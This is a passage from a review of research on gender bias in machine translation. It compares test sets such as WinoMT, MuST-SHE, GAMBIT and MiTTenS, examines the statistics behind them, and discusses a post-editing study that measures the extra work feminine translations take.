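*Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted* (Singh, 2023) raises a similar objection to earlier work on Hindi, which used only gender-neutral sentences. Hindi verbs, adjectives and possessives often show gender, so Singh considers it more useful to test whether a system uses these cues. The paper claims that sentences with such cues are more common than neutral ones, but gives no count to support this.

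Singh first calculated the translation gender bias index (TGBI) of four systems on gender-neutral Hindi sentences. The second test used a sentence about a friend's occupation, with 1,071 occupations and every combination of the speaker's and friend's genders. The Hindi word for "my" and a verb both showed the friend's gender. The third test used 704 Hindi sentences modelled on WinoBias.

| System | TGBI | Female friend right, female speaker | Female friend right, male speaker | Accuracy, longer sentences |
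|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicTrans | 0.742 | 1.6% | 0.7% | 48.9% |
| Google Translate | 0.687 | 98.3% | 97.6% | 69.0% |
| Microsoft Translator | 0.643 | 1.0% | 34.0% | 57.7% |
| AWS Translate | 0.688 | 4.4% | 2.7% | 49.9% |

IndicTrans, an academic system, had the best score on neutral sentences but translated almost every female friend as male. Both results are possible because neutral translations raise the TGBI. If a share *n* of the translations in a set are neutral, the set's score P can't exceed (1 + *n*) / 2, so an average of 0.742 requires that at least 48% of the translations were neutral, averaged over the seven sets of sentences. The high score therefore mainly reflects how often IndicTrans avoided "he" and "she", and is very little evidence of whether it understands a feminine verb.

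This is a good argument against using the TGBI alone, and an equally good one against using only tests with gender cues, since Google's 98% for female friends doesn't measure how it translates Hindi that gives no cue. The third test also penalizes neutral wording. Singh's scoring counts Google's "The secretary asks the mover what to do to help" as a mistake, although it is a good translation.

### Occupations in Greek and French

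Test sets built from templates contain little except the job, and those built from natural sentences cover few jobs well. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues created the GAMBIT data set by having the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 9,805 short English texts, including news reports, conversations and stories, about people whose gender is not revealed. The texts cover every category in the international classification of occupations. People checked the texts, but they are still synthetic, and Claude was also one of the four systems tested.

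Neutral translations made up 10% to 15% of the total in French and less than 10% in Greek. Among the rest, Google Translate, M2M-100 and NLLB used masculine forms for 96% of the people in French, and Claude for 91%. In Greek, the figures ranged from 95% to 98.5%. A few occupations were still always translated with feminine forms. Nurses, midwives, cleaners and secretaries were consistently among the occupations most often given feminine forms, and chief executives among those most often given masculine ones.

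Some of these results look worse when judged by the workforce standard. Google translated nearly all personal care workers as men in Greek, although most of these workers in Greece are women. Claude translated slightly more than 60% of them as men.

Both systems also translated every legislator as a man. Men held 92.3% of these positions in Greece in 2014 but 56.2% in 2022, so the output contains 8 percentage points too many men by the older figure and 44 by the newer one. A system's measured bias could therefore rise sharply even if its output stayed the same, and it would differ again with statistics from Cyprus, where people also speak Greek. Comparing the output with equal shares of men and women avoids this problem, but it requires a system to translate half of all midwives as men.

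### Scorers with a preference

There is little dispute over standards when a test evaluates a program that scores translations, because a masculine and a feminine translation of an ambiguous source deserve the same score if they are otherwise identical. In *GAMBIT+*, Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025) created pairs of masculine and feminine translations from the GAMBIT texts for 33 language pairs, with English, Turkish and Finnish as sources and 11 target languages. Each language pair has 8,771 texts.

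All ten scoring programs gave the masculine and feminine versions different scores, and the difference was statistically significant in every language. Most occupations with the largest differences followed stereotypes. Plumbers and ships' engineers scored higher in the masculine, and midwives and child care workers scored higher in the feminine. The differences in favor of the masculine were larger. On a scale adjusted for each program's range of scores, the ten occupations with the largest masculine advantage had average differences between 15% and 18%, while the largest feminine advantage was 7%. A developer who used these programs to choose between translations would favor masculine forms and stereotypes.

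The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. One program, UvA-MT, has an average difference equal to 104% of its range, which is impossible if the range includes all its scores. UvA-MT also translated only English sources, so its inclusion alone could explain why the average difference was larger for English than for Turkish and Finnish. Filandrianos and colleagues tentatively attribute this effect to the English language.

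### Measuring a system's doubt

Most translation systems show one output but calculate probabilities for many. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos argue that a fair system should be confident when the source reveals a person's gender and uncertain when it doesn't. They took WinoMT sentences with "he", "she" and "they", sampled 128 translations of each sentence from a system, and measured how much the translations differed in meaning. The table gives the results for OPUS-MT, where higher values mean more uncertainty.

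| Target language | Gender accuracy | Uncertainty with "he" or "she" | Uncertainty with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 68.0% | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| French | 64.3% | 1.79 | 1.43 |
| Ukrainian | 45.3% | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| Russian | 48.6% | 1.56 | 1.68 |

The Spanish and French systems translate better and get more genders right than the Ukrainian and Russian systems, but they are more certain when the source leaves gender open than when it reveals it. They should be less certain, as the Ukrainian and Russian systems are. This pattern held for 11 of the 12 systems in the study. Accuracy on clear cases therefore doesn't guarantee appropriate uncertainty on unclear ones, which is another reason to test both.

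Perfect accuracy on sentences that reveal gender can hide a default, as one sentence about a mechanic shows. When the sentence used "they", all 128 translations in each of the four languages used the masculine for the mechanic. When it used "she", the Ukrainian system used the feminine in 72 of 128 translations. The researchers then edited the system to weaken its associations between occupations and gender, which raised the number to 128. But the edited system also used the feminine in every translation of the sentence with "they", so its default had changed from masculine to feminine.

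The measure responds to any difference in meaning, so it may reflect uncertainty about the verb rather than the mechanic's gender. It also relies on probabilities that users don't see. A system that gives the masculine form a probability of 60% is quite uncertain, but if it always shows the most likely translation, every user will see the masculine form.

### Singular "they"

Writers often use "they" for one person to avoid specifying a gender, so neutral wording is the most natural standard for the translation. Dawkins and colleagues tested systems against this standard by replacing the narrator's "he said" or "she said" with "they said" in the WMT24 passages about stereotyped characters. The 21 systems gave 46 results, counting Spanish, Czech and Icelandic separately.

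With "they" in the source, masculine forms increased and feminine ones decreased in 45 of the 46 systems. Only five showed a clear increase in neutral adjectives, and none of these was translating into Spanish. One commercial service had used masculine and feminine Czech adjectives equally often, at 41% each, but with "they" the shares were 76% masculine and 2% feminine.

The grammar of the target language doesn't fully explain this, since all three languages have neutral alternatives for many of the adjectives. In separate trials in 2025, ChatGPT and Claude 3.7 gave masculine translations by default. When asked to consider gender, they offered a masculine and a feminine version. They used neutral wording only after a reminder that gender isn't binary. ChatGPT, for example, then replaced "muscular" with a phrase meaning "having muscles".

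A translation's word choice can also reflect a stereotype even when its grammar is neutral. Dawkins and colleagues found that some systems translated "modest" as "humble" for a man and "covered" for a woman, and "thick" as "dumb" or "fat". If neither word changes form with gender, a test that checks only endings will count both translations as neutral.

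## The same systems tested on written and natural text

Levy and colleagues compared BUG with WinoMT using different systems. Few researchers have tested the same systems on both written and natural text and scored them comparably. Apart from later comparisons of WinoMT with BUG, the evidence comes mainly from three studies, the newest from 2024. One tested eight systems in Catalan and seven of them in Spanish, another tested a training method in French and Italian, and the third tested three multilingual models and several retrained versions in up to ten languages. Two larger comparisons, from 2025 and 2026, measured something different on each kind of text.

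### Two Basque test sets

*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* describes two test sets, one written and one natural, that researchers at the University of the Basque Country released in March 2026. The researchers ran 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, on both sets.

The written set, WinoMTeus, adapts WinoMT. GPT-4o translated the sentences into Basque, and the researchers corrected the translations using a glossary of 78 occupations. Basque has no word for "he" or "she", so sentences that differed only in the pronoun became identical, and removing the duplicates left 1,827. Unlike WinoMT, the Basque set has no correct gender to check translations against, because nothing in the sentences shows whether a housekeeper, for example, is a woman or a man. The researchers had systems translate the sentences into Spanish and French, then compared the gender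 given to each occupation with employment figures for the Basque Country.

All the systems used too many masculine forms. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the employment figures, but the published scores imply that the systems translated about 85% of housekeepers as men in Spanish and 90% in French. Nurses were the only workers whom several systems translated mostly as women.

The researchers also calculated the correlation between the share of women in each occupation in the translations and the real share. For Spanish, it ranged from 0.07 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.49 for GPT-5, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A system could have a high correlation and still translate almost everyone as a man, for example if it made 2% of carpenters and 10% of secretaries women.

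The natural set, FLORES+Gender, uses sentences from Wikimedia news, travel and children's pages. The researchers found 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences that mention a person of stated gender, and wrote a version of each for the other gender. Systems translate both versions into Basque. The researchers compare the overall quality of the two translations rather than count gender errors, because Basque rarely shows gender. They use one score based on matching characters and words and another based on the number of corrections needed.

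The differences were small. By the first score, 11 of the 15 systems did better on the masculine version of the Spanish sentences, but never by more than half a point. With English, 13 did better on the feminine version. Five of the 60 comparisons (two scores, two source languages and 15 systems) were significant at the 5% level, where about three would be expected by chance. Even the better feminine results with English may come from the 155 sentences or their reference translations, which were the same for every system.

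The results from the two sets are therefore compatible. One set tests which gender a system adds when the source has none, and the other tests whether the rest of the translation gets worse when the source mentions a woman. A system could translate every "housekeeper" as masculine in Spanish and still translate sentences about women into Basque as well as it translates sentences about men.

In *Hearing to Translate*, Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) similarly tested 22 speech translation systems on both kinds of text. For sentences written to test gender bias, they used WinoST, a spoken version of WinoMT, and compared F1 scores for the women and men in the sentences. For natural text, they used FLEURS, in which people read ordinary sentences aloud, and compared translation quality for female and male speakers. Phi-4-Multimodal's F1 score on WinoST was 65.8% lower for women than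 for men, but on FLEURS the model translated female speakers from English slightly better than male speakers.

A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put systems in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Across the 20 systems with both results for translation from English, the correlation is about −0.1. There is little reason to expect a system that handles women's voices well to use the word "she" correctly, so this result isn't evidence against WinoST.

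WinoST also showed that the gap depended far more on the language model that translated the transcript than on the speech recogniser that produced it. Papi and colleagues combined each of four speech recognisers with each of three language models. Whichever recogniser they used, the gap was 17% to 19% with Aya, 25% to 27% with Gemma 3, and −3% to −5% with Tower+.

### MiTTenS and leaked test sentences

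*MiTTenS* (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024) combines written and natural passages in one test of gender translation. It covers 26 languages, including Lingala and Assamese, for which few tests exist. The table gives the number of passages of each type.

| Passages | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, from news sites and Wikipedia biographies | 448 | 0 |
| Generated | 848 | 1,090 |
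| Handwritten | 592 | 654 |

The published results don't allow a direct comparison of written and natural text because they cover only translation into English, for which there are no natural passages. Each passage translated into English mentions one person of known gender, so a program can check the output for "he" or "she". Robinson and colleagues left the evaluation of translations from English to others because it needs human judges.

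Their results do show how much the type of written passage matters. GPT-4 was right 99.1% of the time overall in December 2023, but only 66.7% of the time in its worst combination of language, gender and passage type. For Mistral 7B the figures were 92.7% and 14.3%. The hardest passages were usually those where the only cue to gender is a noun such as "aunt", or where the cue comes late. In one Spanish example, only the end of the sentence shows that the person is a female librarian, but the English translation has to start with "She".

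The worst-case figures are less precise than they look. Six of the seven figures match multiples of one-seventh, such as 71.4% (5/7), which suggests that some groups contained only seven passages. If a system gets five of seven passages right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 29% to 96%.

Robinson and colleagues also took precautions against leakage, where test sentences end up in a model's training data. A model that has seen a sentence with its correct translation may repeat the right gender without working it out. The researchers generated many passages from scratch and published the origin of those taken from elsewhere. They also put a unique string of characters, called a canary, in the files so that developers can find them and remove them from training data. The canary works only if developers look for it, and anyone who copies a passage to another website may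 leave it out.

For long passages translated into English, the test uses generated biographies instead of Google's Translated Wikipedia Biographies, which models may already have seen. But some passages for translation from English are adapted from that collection, so the natural part of the test is also the part models are most likely to have seen.

Leakage is a risk for written sets too, since the sentences in WinoMT have been online since 2018. But it may inflate scores on natural text more, because sources such as TED talks come with published translations that show the correct gender. WinoMT has no reference translations, so a model that has memorised one of its English sentences still has to choose a gender in Spanish.

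Leakage could look like gender bias in an edited set. The original FLORES sentences have been public for years, while the versions for the other gender are new. About 60% of the Spanish sentences use a masculine form for people in general, as in *los parisinos* for Parisians. A model that had memorised the originals would do better on these masculine versions for reasons unrelated to how it treats women. Three of the 15 systems did have a clearer masculine advantage on such sentences, but this could also be because *los parisinos* is more common than *las parisinas*. Robinson and colleagues didn't test whether any model had seen their passages, so their study doesn't show how much leakage changes a score.

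### One training method, two tests

Most training text mentions more men than women. In the training data for *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training* (Choubey, Currey and colleagues, 2021), sentences with only masculine cues outnumbered those with only feminine cues by at least 2.6 to 1. The paper's method uses a system's own output to add gender-balanced examples.

1. They trained an ordinary translation system.
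2. They searched English text for sentences with only feminine or only masculine pronouns and gendered words.
3. The system translated these sentences, and a program discarded any translation that contained a word of the other grammatical gender.
4. They kept equal numbers of feminine and masculine sentences, added them to the original data and trained a new system.

The filter in the third step rejects a correct German sentence about a woman if the sentence also contains a masculine noun for a thing, such as *Anteil* (share). This rule removed about 76% of the feminine sentences in German and about 96% in French.

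Choubey and colleagues used WinoMT to test the systems in five languages, before and after this training. For French and Italian, they also used the part of MuST-SHE in which the text reveals the person's gender. Both tests measure whether a system uses a gender cue in the source. The table gives accuracy in percent. The MuST-SHE figures average the results for feminine and masculine words, and the last column leaves out words that the system produced in neither form.

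| Language | Training | WinoMT | MuST-SHE, all annotated words | MuST-SHE, scored words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Ordinary | 38.8 | 45.7 | 68.7 |
| Italian | With added sentences | 50.0 | 51.8 | 78.5 |
| French | Ordinary | 66.2 | 62.8 | 86.8 |
| French | With added sentences | 71.0 | 63.9 | 89.3 |

WinoMT and MuST-SHE both show an improvement, and both show a larger one in Italian, for which the original system had only 161,000 training sentences, against 35.7 million for French. The gains on the two tests are closer in size when the MuST-SHE words that can't be scored are left out. In Italian, the gain is 11.2 points on WinoMT, while on MuST-SHE it is 6.1 points over all the annotated words and 9.8 points over those that can be scored. In French, the gain of 4.8 points on WinoMT is larger than either MuST-SHE figure, 1.1 and 2.5.

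Accuracy improved more on feminine words than on masculine words, a difference the averages don't show. In Italian, accuracy on feminine words rose from 32.5% to 41.9% of all annotated words, and accuracy on masculine words rose from 58.8% to 61.6%. In French, feminine accuracy rose by 3.4 points and masculine accuracy fell by 1.2 points, a drop small enough to be chance.

In the same study, the results from WinoMT's scoring program differed from the judgments of fluent speakers, who checked 100 of the translations in each of three languages. In Italian, the share they judged correct rose from 50% to 65% after the extra training, a larger gain than the program measured. In Russian, they judged 80% of the ordinary system's translations correct, while the program measured 34.1% accuracy on the full set. They saw no improvement after the extra training, although the program measured a gain of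 4.9 points.

Part of the disagreement comes from translations that leave gender open. Italian *la guardia* (the guard) is grammatically feminine but can refer to a man, so the speakers accepted it for a guard called "he", but the program didn't. *GFST* (2021), the published version of the paper, adds that the program marked 67% of such translations by the retrained Italian system as wrong. But the speakers found such translations in at most 11% of any sample, too few to explain the 46-point difference in Russian. A disagreement between WinoMT and a natural test may therefore come from the program that reads the word endings, even when the same systems were tested on both.

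### Similar rankings, different gains

Lee and colleagues compared four ways of retraining SMaLL-100, a small multilingual model, for translation into German. They tested each version on WinoMT and on MT-GenEval's paired sentences, half of them natural and half edited, using the strict scoring rule for those pairs. The original model scored 57.4% on WinoMT and 54.7% on MT-GenEval. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

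| Extra training | WinoMT | MT-GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered self-training | +2.5 | +2.6 |
| Real sentences, balanced by gender | +15.5 | +2.0 |
| 388 handwritten sentences about occupations | +20.6 | +4.0 |
| Lee and colleagues' own method | +27.3 | +13.0 |

The rankings are almost the same. Only the first two methods change places, with a difference of 0.6 points, and the rank correlation for the five versions is 0.9. A developer would choose the same method with either test, but one who used only WinoMT would expect a far larger benefit from most of the methods.

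The handwritten sentences pair a pronoun with an occupation, just as WinoMT does, so some of that gain may come from their similarity to the test. This similarity can't explain the 15.5 points gained from real sentences. The strict rule also lowers scores on MT-GenEval because it rejects correct synonyms, but the last method still gained 13 points, so there was room for improvement.

The two tests also rank the models in the same order. When Lee and colleagues averaged the results over languages, NLLB-200 beat M2M-100, which beat SMaLL-100, on both tests. Adding the versions they retrained with their own method gives six systems, and both tests rank all six in the same order. The six are not fully independent, since three are improved copies of the others.

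Sant and colleagues produced the broadest ranking by running the same systems on WinoMT, Gold BUG and MuST-SHE. They concluded that language models were more biased than dedicated translation systems. On WinoMT in Catalan, the four translation systems averaged 54.6% and the four language models, without the special prompt, averaged 47.1%. On MuST-SHE, the averages were 88.6% and 89.0%, and the gender gap was about the same for both groups, so their conclusion depends on the test.

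The paper doesn't report correlations, but readers can calculate them from the published accuracies. The Spanish column leaves out Google Translate because the scoring program apparently failed to read many of its translations of Gold BUG.

| Tests compared | Catalan, 8 systems | Spanish, 6 systems |
|---|---|---|
| WinoMT and Gold BUG | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| WinoMT and MuST-SHE | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Gold BUG and MuST-SHE | 0.10 | 0.31 |

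Gold BUG ranks the systems almost exactly as WinoMT does, although Gold BUG's sentences are natural and WinoMT's are written for testing. Both sets pair an occupation with a pronoun, and the same program scores them. Gold BUG's ranking is less like that of MuST-SHE, which also uses natural text. MuST-SHE covers other kinds of words and cues, and its scoring checks for particular words from a reference translation. What a test covers and how it is scored may therefore matter more than whether its sentences are written or natural.

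M2M-100 strongly affects these numbers. It came third on WinoMT in both languages and last on MuST-SHE in both. Without it, the Catalan correlation between those tests rises from 0.29 to 0.54. The published MuST-SHE results for two Catalan systems are identical in every column, which may be a copying error. With only eight systems, a correlation of 0.29 could reflect anything from moderate disagreement to strong agreement, but the 0.90 between WinoMT and Gold BUG is unlikely to be chance.

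The accuracy gains from the prompt that Sant and colleagues wrote for the chat version of Llama 2 differed greatly between test sets. The gains are given in percentage points.

| Language | WinoMT | Gold BUG | MuST-SHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | +12.4 | +2.0 | +0.3 |
| Spanish | +11.7 | +4.8 | +1.0 |

The prompt contains five invented examples modelled on WinoMT and shows the model how to link the pronoun to the right person. Sant and colleagues tried six new prompts on WinoMT and kept the one that scored best, which also favours WinoMT. The model had less room to improve on MuST-SHE, where it already got 88.1% right in Catalan, but this explains only part of the difference in improvement, because the prompt removed 23% of the model's errors on WinoMT and less than 3% on MuST-SHE.

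## A post-editing study of what gender errors cost users

A prompt that adds 12 points on WinoMT and almost none on MuST-SHE could help users a lot or hardly at all, and we need evidence from outside the benchmarks to tell which. One candidate is the time people spend correcting translations, because they have to do that work whether or not anyone scores the output. If a text about a woman takes longer to correct than one about a man, the difference measures worse service, the harm that neither the gender gap nor the stereotype gap covers.

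Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *What the Harm?*, apparently for the first time. They had searched the main archive of language technology research and found 105 papers on gender in machine translation. Only 24 involved people in assessing bias, and in 18 of those, people judged translations rather than used them.

### One translation, two corrections

The researchers ran samples of 250 English sentences through Google Translate. Participants then edited the output so that it referred to people in the feminine or, in a separate version, in the masculine. The researchers also told them to fix other essential errors but not to make changes that were only a matter of taste. The participants were 74 professional translators and 14 Italian high-school students with a good command of English.

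All the sentences came from existing tests. One sample contains paired sentences from MT-GenEval, in which the English shows the person's gender, so the feminine and masculine versions have separate translations. Another comes from MT-GenEval's context part but leaves out the context, so a sentence such as "Hatoyama worked as assistant professor" doesn't show the person's gender. In the MuST-SHE sample, speakers talk about themselves. Where the English doesn't show gender, the feminine and masculine versions start from the same translation, so differences in the starting text can't make one version harder to edit.

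Each participant edited about 15 sentences into the feminine and 15 into the masculine, so each person's speed affected both conditions about equally. No one edited the same translation twice. The editing program recorded the time. Savoldi and colleagues measured the edits with the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), which counts the words a person inserted, deleted, replaced or moved per 100 words. The table gives the total time for 250 sentences and the HTER.

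| Editors and language | Sample | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Edits, feminine | Edits, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, Italian | MT-GenEval pairs | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Professionals, Italian | MuST-SHE | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| Professionals, Italian | MT-GenEval, no context | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| Professionals, Spanish | MT-GenEval, no context | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 14.9 | 5.8 |
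| Professionals, German | MT-GenEval, no context | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Students, Italian | MT-GenEval, no context | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 13.2 | 1.8 |

The feminine version took more work in every row, and all the differences are statistically significant. On average it took 2 hours 27 minutes, compared with 1 hour 8 minutes for the masculine version. Savoldi and colleagues summarise the results as twice the time and four times the edits, but the average edit rates, 12.7 and 4.0, differ by a factor of 3.2. Four is roughly the average of the six separate ratios. The very low masculine edit rates for German and for the students raise that average.

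Ratios are generally a poor guide to the extra work in this study. Students and professionals working on the same Italian sample needed almost the same extra effort for the feminine version. The students made 11.4 more edits per 100 words than in the masculine version and took 98 minutes longer, while the professionals made 11.0 more and took 101 minutes longer. Yet the increase in edits was 636% for the students and 202% for the professionals, because the students mostly ignored errors unrelated to gender and so made fewer edits in the masculine version.

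The time ratios are also too high because the researchers counted zero time for sentences that needed no editing, although someone still had to read them. In the Italian sample without context, professionals left 180 of the 250 masculine sentences unchanged but only 7 of the feminine ones. If checking an unchanged sentence took ten seconds, the feminine version would have taken 1.8 times as long as the masculine one instead of 2.8 times.

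The evidence that the gap is large is much stronger than the evidence for its exact size. When a second group of translators repeated 125 of these sentences, the feminine version took them 40 minutes longer, compared with 46 for the first group.

### Who pays for the extra work

Savoldi and colleagues also calculated a price for the three Italian samples edited by professionals, which average 5,629 words. They assumed a full translation rate of €0.09 per word and two common methods of discounting it for post-editing.

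Some agencies pay by the number of edits. In the price list that the researchers used, a text with up to 10 edits per 100 words is charged at 35% of the full rate, and one with 10 to 20 edits at 40%. The feminine version, with an average of 10.9 edits, would cost €202.63, about €25 more than the masculine version, which averaged 4.6 edits and would cost €177.30. This difference depends on the feminine average being just above the 10-edit threshold. Priced separately, the MuST-SHE sample and the MT-GenEval pairs would cost the same in both genders, because their feminine versions needed only about 8 edits per 100 words.

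Other agencies set a fixed price per word in advance, which comes to €177.30 here for either version, so extra editing time lowers the translator's hourly pay. At the recorded speeds, a translator would earn about €65 an hour for the feminine version and €116 for the masculine one. Both figures are too high, especially the masculine one, because they leave out the time spent reading unchanged sentences.

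### Why the samples gave different results

The extra time for Italian ranged from 47 to 101 minutes depending on the text sample. Most of the variation comes from whether the English shows gender and how many gender-marked words the translation needs. Dividing the extra time by the number of gender-marked words in the reference translations separates the effects of the two.

| Italian sample | English shows gender | Gender-marked words per sentence | Extra time per sentence | Extra time per gender-marked word |
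|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-GenEval pairs | Yes | 4.6 | 11 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| MuST-SHE | No | 1.6 | 16 seconds | 10 seconds |
| MT-GenEval, no context | No | 2.4 | 24 seconds | 10 seconds |

When the English showed the person's gender, Google Translate got many of the feminine forms right, but editors still changed 142 of the feminine sentences and 83 of the masculine ones.

The two samples without gender cues needed quite different amounts of editing per sentence, but about the same amount per gender-marked word. The difference per sentence therefore comes mostly from how many gender-marked words each sample contains. Savoldi and colleagues suggest that the MT-GenEval sample needed more work partly because it contains more occupations, which are especially prone to bias, but by this calculation that explains little of the difference. Correcting a masculine default takes about as much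 work in *professore* as in a participle or an adjective, so the total work for a text depends mainly on how often it refers to people.

All three samples come from natural text or edited versions of it. Participants post-edited no translations of WinoMT sentences, so the study can't show whether a score on sentences constructed for a test predicts how much work it takes to correct translations of ordinary ones.

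### How closely the scores tracked the work

To compare this editing effort with an automatic score, Savoldi and colleagues computed BLEU for each translation against a feminine and a masculine reference. The difference between the two scores correlated only weakly with the differences in edits (−0.19) and time per word (−0.18). The correlations are negative because better translations tend to get higher BLEU scores and need less editing. Correlations of this size account for about 4% of the variation. Two other quality measures did no better, and Savoldi and colleagues concluded that existing bias measures don't reliably reflect the harm to users.

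Those correlations compare single sentences. The published totals for whole samples give a different impression.

| Professionals' sample | BLEU gap | Extra edits per 100 words | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, MT-GenEval pairs | 2.0 | 3.0 | 47 min |
| Italian, MuST-SHE | 6.4 | 4.9 | 66 min |
| Italian, MT-GenEval, no context | 9.2 | 11.0 | 101 min |
| Spanish, MT-GenEval, no context | 11.0 | 9.1 | 59 min |
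| German, MT-GenEval, no context | 10.2 | 13.1 | 102 min |

Here the BLEU gap correlates at 0.87 with the extra edits and 0.61 with the extra time. Five samples are too few to establish a relationship, but BLEU puts the three Italian samples in the right order.

Noise in single sentences probably explains much of the contrast. One wrong ending lowers BLEU a lot if the surrounding words match the reference, but hardly at all if the system worded them differently. The human figures are noisy too, because a different person edited each version of a sentence, so the difference between versions partly reflects the editors' speed and taste. The two human measures, edits and time, have a correlation of only 0.54. Much of this noise averages out over 250 sentences.

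Savoldi and colleagues also argue that the automatic scores understate the problem, since they differ by at most 27% between the genders. Those percentages aren't comparable with the ones for human edits. One of the automatic scores, the translation edit rate (TER), counts the edits needed to turn the output into an existing reference translation. For the Italian sample without context, TER was 8.3 edits per 100 words higher in the feminine, not far below the difference of 11.0 in human edits. The increase is 18% for TER and 202% for human edits because TER also counts harmless differences in wording, so its masculine baseline is 47 edits per 100 words, compared with 5.5 for human edits.

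The comparison also leaves out the measures that researchers had developed to replace BLEU for gender bias. Savoldi and colleagues didn't test the share of gender-marked words in the correct form, some version of which can be calculated with both MuST-SHE and MT-GenEval. And since they used only Google Translate, they couldn't test whether a better-scoring system's translations take less work to correct, which a developer choosing between systems would need to know.

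### Instructions, sentences and unnoticed errors

Telling participants which gender to produce is realistic for people who translate texts about themselves, but the instructions covered everyone whose gender the English left open. In "The doctor and some of the patients had signed off to purchase it", an editor producing the feminine version had to make the patients feminine as well as the doctor, which a translator working for a female doctor would have no reason to do. Savoldi and colleagues found that 40 of the 250 Italian references had left someone's gender unchanged, and rewrote those references to match the task. Such sentences add work almost only to the feminine version, because Google Translate had usually made everyone masculine already.

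The selection of sentences has a similar effect. Every sentence refers to someone whose gender the translation has to show, which is typical of a CV or biography but not of most other text. For MuST-SHE, the researchers kept only sentences in which Google's output contained at least one of the annotated words, which removed many translations that had avoided marking gender by using neutral wording. They argue that bias would still be present in ordinary text but harder to detect. The bias may run in the same direction there, but the average cost per page would be much lower. The researchers compared the scores with people's post-editing work, but did not check whether the benchmark sentences resemble what people translate.

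A more basic limitation is that correction time leaves out errors that nobody notices. In *Sesgos invisibles* ("Invisible biases"), Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano (2025) studied 29 professional translators who had no instructions about gender. Between December 2022 and April 2023, the translators edited Spanish translations of news from the European Medicines Agency to a publishable standard. DeepL had translated the title of the agency's executive director, a woman named Emer Cooke, as the masculine *director ejecutivo*, and 30% of the translators left it in the masculine.

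The paper names only three people who did so, which is 10% of 29. The percentages fit a group of ten, perhaps those who received DeepL's version of that text rather than a human or already edited one. If so, the true rate could be from 7% to 65%. None of the 29 changed *expertos* (experts) to the neutral *especialistas*, but many Spanish writers would consider the masculine plural correct there.

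Savoldi and colleagues' measures would count an editor who missed *director ejecutivo* as having saved time. The error would then reach readers, and the figures would leave out its harm to them or to Cooke. People who can't read the target language are even worse off, because they can't correct anything.

### User studies since 2024

No replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, and the proceedings of the field's specialist workshop contain none for 2025 or 2026. The original study used only one system, which is now old, and people increasingly translate with language models, so nobody knows how large the gap in editing work is today.

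The largest later study of users, *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), is not limited to gender errors. In it, 174 English speakers recorded requests, such as a description of symptoms for a pharmacist, and one of four systems translated each request into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker answered questions about the message, and a bilingual judge marked the answers and rated the translation. The English speakers saw these results and then rated, on a five-point scale, their satisfaction with the translation, their trust in it and their willingness to use it.

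Men's ratings were similar across the three language groups, but women's differed. White American women gave an average rating of 4.18, and women whose first language was Hindi gave 3.69. Among the Hindi speakers, the judges scored women's translations higher than men's, but the women rated theirs less usable. Quality scores alone would have suggested that the system served these women better than the men.

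The share of questions answered correctly correlated at 0.63 with the speakers' ratings, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for automatic quality scores. The higher correlation may partly reflect the study's design, since speakers saw the answers before rating but didn't see the automatic scores. The ratings are also a poor measure of misgendering. The speakers didn't know Portuguese, and the questions focused on key facts such as names and quantities, so a woman whose translation called her *cansado* (tired, masculine) would probably never find out.

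Other recent work also gives reason to doubt quality scores. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between one such score and success in tasks that depend on the translation, including a diplomacy game. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) examines 6,000 translations by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 131 met at most half of a checklist for successful communication, even though one scoring program gave them top-quarter scores and two others found no errors. One published example is an Arabic sentence with the wrong level of formality and the wrong gender agreement.

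Measures of time and edits also leave out how the work feels to the person doing it. *QE4PE* (2025) studied post-editing by professional translators and found that their perceptions differed from the measured improvements in quality. Savoldi and colleagues didn't ask their participants how tiring or annoying the corrections were.

Better editing tools could reduce the time users spend correcting gender errors, even if translation systems kept the same defaults. *The past and future of Fairslator* (Měchura, 2026) describes plans for a program that detects an unjustified choice of gender, asks the user what they meant and offers a rewritten sentence to accept with one click. With such a tool, a woman could correct a whole sentence as fast as a single ending, but the time saved would not show whether the system had become less biased.
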